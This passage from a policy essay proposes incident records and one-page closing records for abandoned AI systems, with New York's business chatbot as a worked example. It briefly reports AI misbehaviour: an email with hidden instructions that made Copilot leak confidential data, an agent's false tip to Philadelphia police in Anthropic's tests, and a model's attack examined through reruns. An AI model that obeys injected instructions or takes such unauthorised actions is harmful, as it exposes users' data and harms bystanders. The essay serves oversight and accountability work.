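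Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would give the exact model and system versions, settings that affect the output, the tools and what they could do, and logs with sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the event. For a severe incident, it might also give investigators secure access to the model to rerun the event. Reruns can add a lot to an investigation. The UK AI Security Institute used them to rule out ignorance as the whole explanation for Mythos 5's attack.

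Developers can't keep every log forever. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It kept nothing for some business customers, under agreements with them. If a 30-day limit had applied to Anthropic's own tests, the logs of the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have been deleted before the company discovered the tip. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent can spend money, use someone's accounts or take other risky actions.

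Even a well-documented fault can be hard to explain without these records. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices describing it don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as suspicious but followed it anyway. Those two faults might need different remedies. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish them, although it doesn't always match what led to the output.

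### A minimal closing record

Most abandoned systems don't justify a full investigation. A one-page record with six fields would still be a large improvement: the system's purpose, its exposure, the known failures, the suspected cause, the reason for ending it and the evidence kept. Here is the record for New York's business chatbot, filled in from public sources:

| Field | Known | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
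| Purpose | Answer business owners' questions from city web pages and help them avoid fines, from October 2023 to February 2026 | The accuracy the city considered good enough |
| Exposure | More than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 | Total questions and users over the whole period |
| Failures | Illegal advice on housing vouchers, tips and cash in 2024; inconsistent answers; 7% to 15% of questions without an accurate answer in August 2025 | Accuracy in most other months; how many people followed bad advice |
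| Suspected cause | Only outsiders' guesses, such as missing documents or an overly strict filter | The city's own diagnosis |
| Reason for ending | The mayor called it "functionally unusable" and wanted to save money | Any internal assessment behind the decision |
| Evidence kept | An official said in 2024 that the city recorded questions and the accuracy of answers | Whether the logs, instructions and document index still exist |

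City staff could probably fill in several of these blanks in an afternoon. They know whether they kept the logs, and could use them to count the total number of questions. But the city may never have had a way to find out how many people followed bad advice. A good form would have separate entries for "not known" and "not disclosed", which look the same to an outsider but call for different remedies.

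The suspected cause is the most valuable field and the easiest to fill in badly. An entry such as "inaccurate answers" would only restate the failure. The owner should name the step that probably failed and give the evidence for this, or say that nobody investigated.

### Would owners fill it in honestly?

A lawyer would advise most owners against writing down a suspected cause, because a claimant could later quote it in court to establish liability. The EU's Code of Practice recognises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the code is voluntary and won't stop a lawsuit. A statute could bar the use of the closing record as evidence while leaving claimants free to prove the same facts from other documents. It should protect honest mistakes but not lies, such as Cruise's false report. Injured people might still lose their best evidence. Limiting the protection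 to systems that ended before anyone suffered serious harm would reduce this problem.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to a one-page record, which needs no code, training data or model, than to complete logs and system documents. It is sensible to give those logs and documents only to investigators. A company may also be less protective of a product it has dropped, unless the product's replacement uses the same components.

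Privacy is a harder problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and families. Removing names often won't hide who wrote a long conversation. Sharing only totals is safer, and journalists learned a lot from the totals Amsterdam gave them. But totals won't explain why an agent took a single strange action, so some investigators will need to read private text under strict rules, and the owner will eventually have to delete it.

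A detailed account can also teach someone how to repeat an attack. Security researchers usually wait to publish until the company has fixed the flaw, and a closing record could follow the same rule. Nobody can attack a system that is switched off, but a delay would still matter when the same model is running in other products. The delay would need a time limit.

Compiling the record will take little work if the owner has counted uses and logged failures from the beginning, and much more if staff have to reconstruct two years of use from old emails. Frimpong's full protocol makes more sense for systems that decide on benefits, jobs or medical care than for a tool that summarised meetings for ten people.

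Protection and redaction can't prevent selective reporting. An owner can say it closed a discriminatory system because of cost, or report many trivial faults and leave out the serious one. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, the company chooses which misalignment to disclose. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter makes the same complaint about the EU's rules for the most capable models, which rely heavily on providers' own declarations, and calls for more capacity to check those declarations.

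Random audits would help. If auditors checked 5% of closing records against the underlying logs, a company that falsified 20 records would have a 64% chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditors might still miss the falsehood, but a large penalty would make the risk hard to ignore. A city that closes one chatbot would face only a 5% chance of an audit, so auditors should probably check closures of high-risk systems more often.

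Requiring owners to explain why they ended a deployment could also discourage them from ending one. A manager who has to write an embarrassing report after closing a chatbot, but no report while it stays online, may leave it running. New York was slow to close its chatbot even without such a requirement. The best remedy is probably to ask for the same figures every year while a system is in use, so that an owner who closes it has to add only the reason and a note of the evidence kept.
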